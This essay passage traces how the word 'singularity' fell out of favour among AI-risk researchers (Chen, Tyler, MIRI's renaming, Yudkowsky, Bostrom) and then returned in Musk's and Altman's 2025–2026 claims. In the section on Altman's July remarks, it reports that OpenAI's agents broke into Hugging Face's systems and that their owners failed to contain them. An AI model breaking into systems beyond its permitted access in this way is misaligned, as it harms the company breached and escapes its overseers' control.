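If the singularity thesis were false, that wouldn't be enough reason to drop the concept either. Nobody will ever build a perpetual-motion machine, but patent examiners need the concept to reject applications for one, and critics of the singularity likewise need a word for what they deny.

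Chen is more persuasive when he asks what the word adds. Hanson applies "singularity" to any "overwhelming departure from prior trends", and Chen compares him with Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, who makes words mean whatever he likes. Hanson could simply use the longer phrase. Chen also grants that superhuman machines might still arrive, and that we can plan for them without talking about a singularity. His proposal would then change only what we call the problem. This is a modest conclusion that many people who take superhuman AI very seriously had reached years before him.

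### How the word fell out of favor

The programmer Tim Tyler, whom Sandberg cited in 2009, was one of the first to call for dropping the concept. In *Against The Singularity*, he says that historians already have a word for radical change, "revolution", and doubts that any future historian will write about "the technological singularity". Like Michael Lorrey in the 1998 discussion of Vinge, he thinks the prediction horizon keeps receding. Tyler's reason is that better data and bigger computers extend our foresight. He accepts the idea of an intelligence explosion but says it "already has a perfectly good name".

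The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky helped to found, dropped "Singularity" from its name in January 2013 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The immediate cause was commercial, not a retreat from the thesis. MIRI (2013) explained that it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University the month before, and had agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organizations. Reputation influenced the choice of the new name. Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The mission, to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, stayed the same.

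Yudkowsky's reason had more to do with what the word had come to mean. He says "singularity" had a much narrower meaning when he started, and has since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations". The singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law. "So forget the word", he writes, and describes an intelligence explosion instead.

Bostrom gave similar reasons in 2014. He wrote that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many different senses, and that it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura of techno-utopianism. Most of these meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he dropped the word and kept two of the ideas behind it, the intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence. He agrees with Chen about the word but defends much of what Chen attacks.

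Others in the field did the same. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, reports that the alignment community no longer uses "singularity" much. LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky published many of his essays, has an entry listing several meanings of the term, which says the site mostly focuses on the intelligence explosion. Researchers now tend to write about superintelligence, takeoff speeds and recursive self-improvement.

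These terms are better because each names one thing, so people who use them know which mechanism they are arguing about. But they still need a quantity and a growth law to be precise. Tyler thinks the intelligence explosion has been under way for years, since computers already write most machine code and companies are self-improving systems. Ord connects the term with the automation of AI research itself, and by that standard the explosion has hardly begun.

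### The word returns

The heads of AI companies took up the word while researchers were dropping it. On 23 February 2025, Elon Musk said that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", as Klainerman records. On 10 June, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He said that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, but that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be", since robots were not yet walking the streets and people still died of disease.

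Readers disagreed about what he meant. Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Klainerman read it as a claim about AI that can improve itself without people, and disputed that claim. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi objected mainly to the reassuring tone, because he thinks things will go badly by default.

Altman's essay takes the term "takeoff" from Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion school and "event horizon" from his Vinge school. But Vinge's core claim was that the future would be stranger than most science fiction, and Altman is struck by how ordinary it has been. Altman also predicts how AI will improve people's lives, which nobody could do if the future lay behind Vinge's opaque wall. A traveler may cross a black hole's event horizon without noticing anything, so Altman's metaphor does fit an uneventful year,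 but it would fit an eventful one as well.

The claims became bolder in 2026. In January, just as his company xAI completed a $20 billion funding round, Musk said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026). He described it as a point of no return and said that AI was growing exponentially. A month later, he called a new social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026). The two dates are hard to reconcile unless "singularity" refers to a general impression of speed.

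In July, Altman said on another podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that he had been waiting for it all his life. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him alongside Musk, who had just repeated that "we are in the Singularity" and that AI was "already superhuman at many things". That month OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported an expert's view that the breach did not prove that the singularity had arrived. The expert has a point, because a successful break-in shows that AI agents are good at hacking and that their owners failed to contain them, but not that the agents can design better successors.

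If Musk and Altman mean by these statements only that technological change is fast and getting faster, they are right, but Kurzweil could have said so in 2001. If they mean that nobody can foresee what comes next, they contradict themselves by making forecasts. If they mean a self-sustaining intelligence explosion, OpenAI's own milestones are evidence against it, since people still direct its research intern. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1970s, and even being "superhuman at many things" falls short of superintelligence as Eden defines it.

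The most charitable reading treats the singularity as a period that may last decades, which Eden's definition allows. Someone in Manchester in 1785 could have said truthfully that he was living through an industrial revolution, but he would have been guessing, because what happened over the following century made it one. Altman may likewise turn out to be right about 2026, though nothing that has happened so far can show it.

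A different claim is that AI development reaches a point of no return, after which people can no longer stop or reverse it. This is separate from speed, since people might be unable to stop a slow technology but able to stop a fast one. Whether they can stop AI depends on governments, companies and the supply of chips, and the only way to find out is for somebody to seriously try.

Both men are selling something, and Electrek (2026) suspects Musk of trying to tie Tesla to the enthusiasm for AI while its car sales fall. That motive wouldn't make him wrong, and Electrek's more useful evidence is his record. In 2024 Musk predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, and when that year ended without it, he moved the date to 2026. The first prediction clearly failed, but "We are in the Singularity" can't fail in that way because it has no date or threshold.
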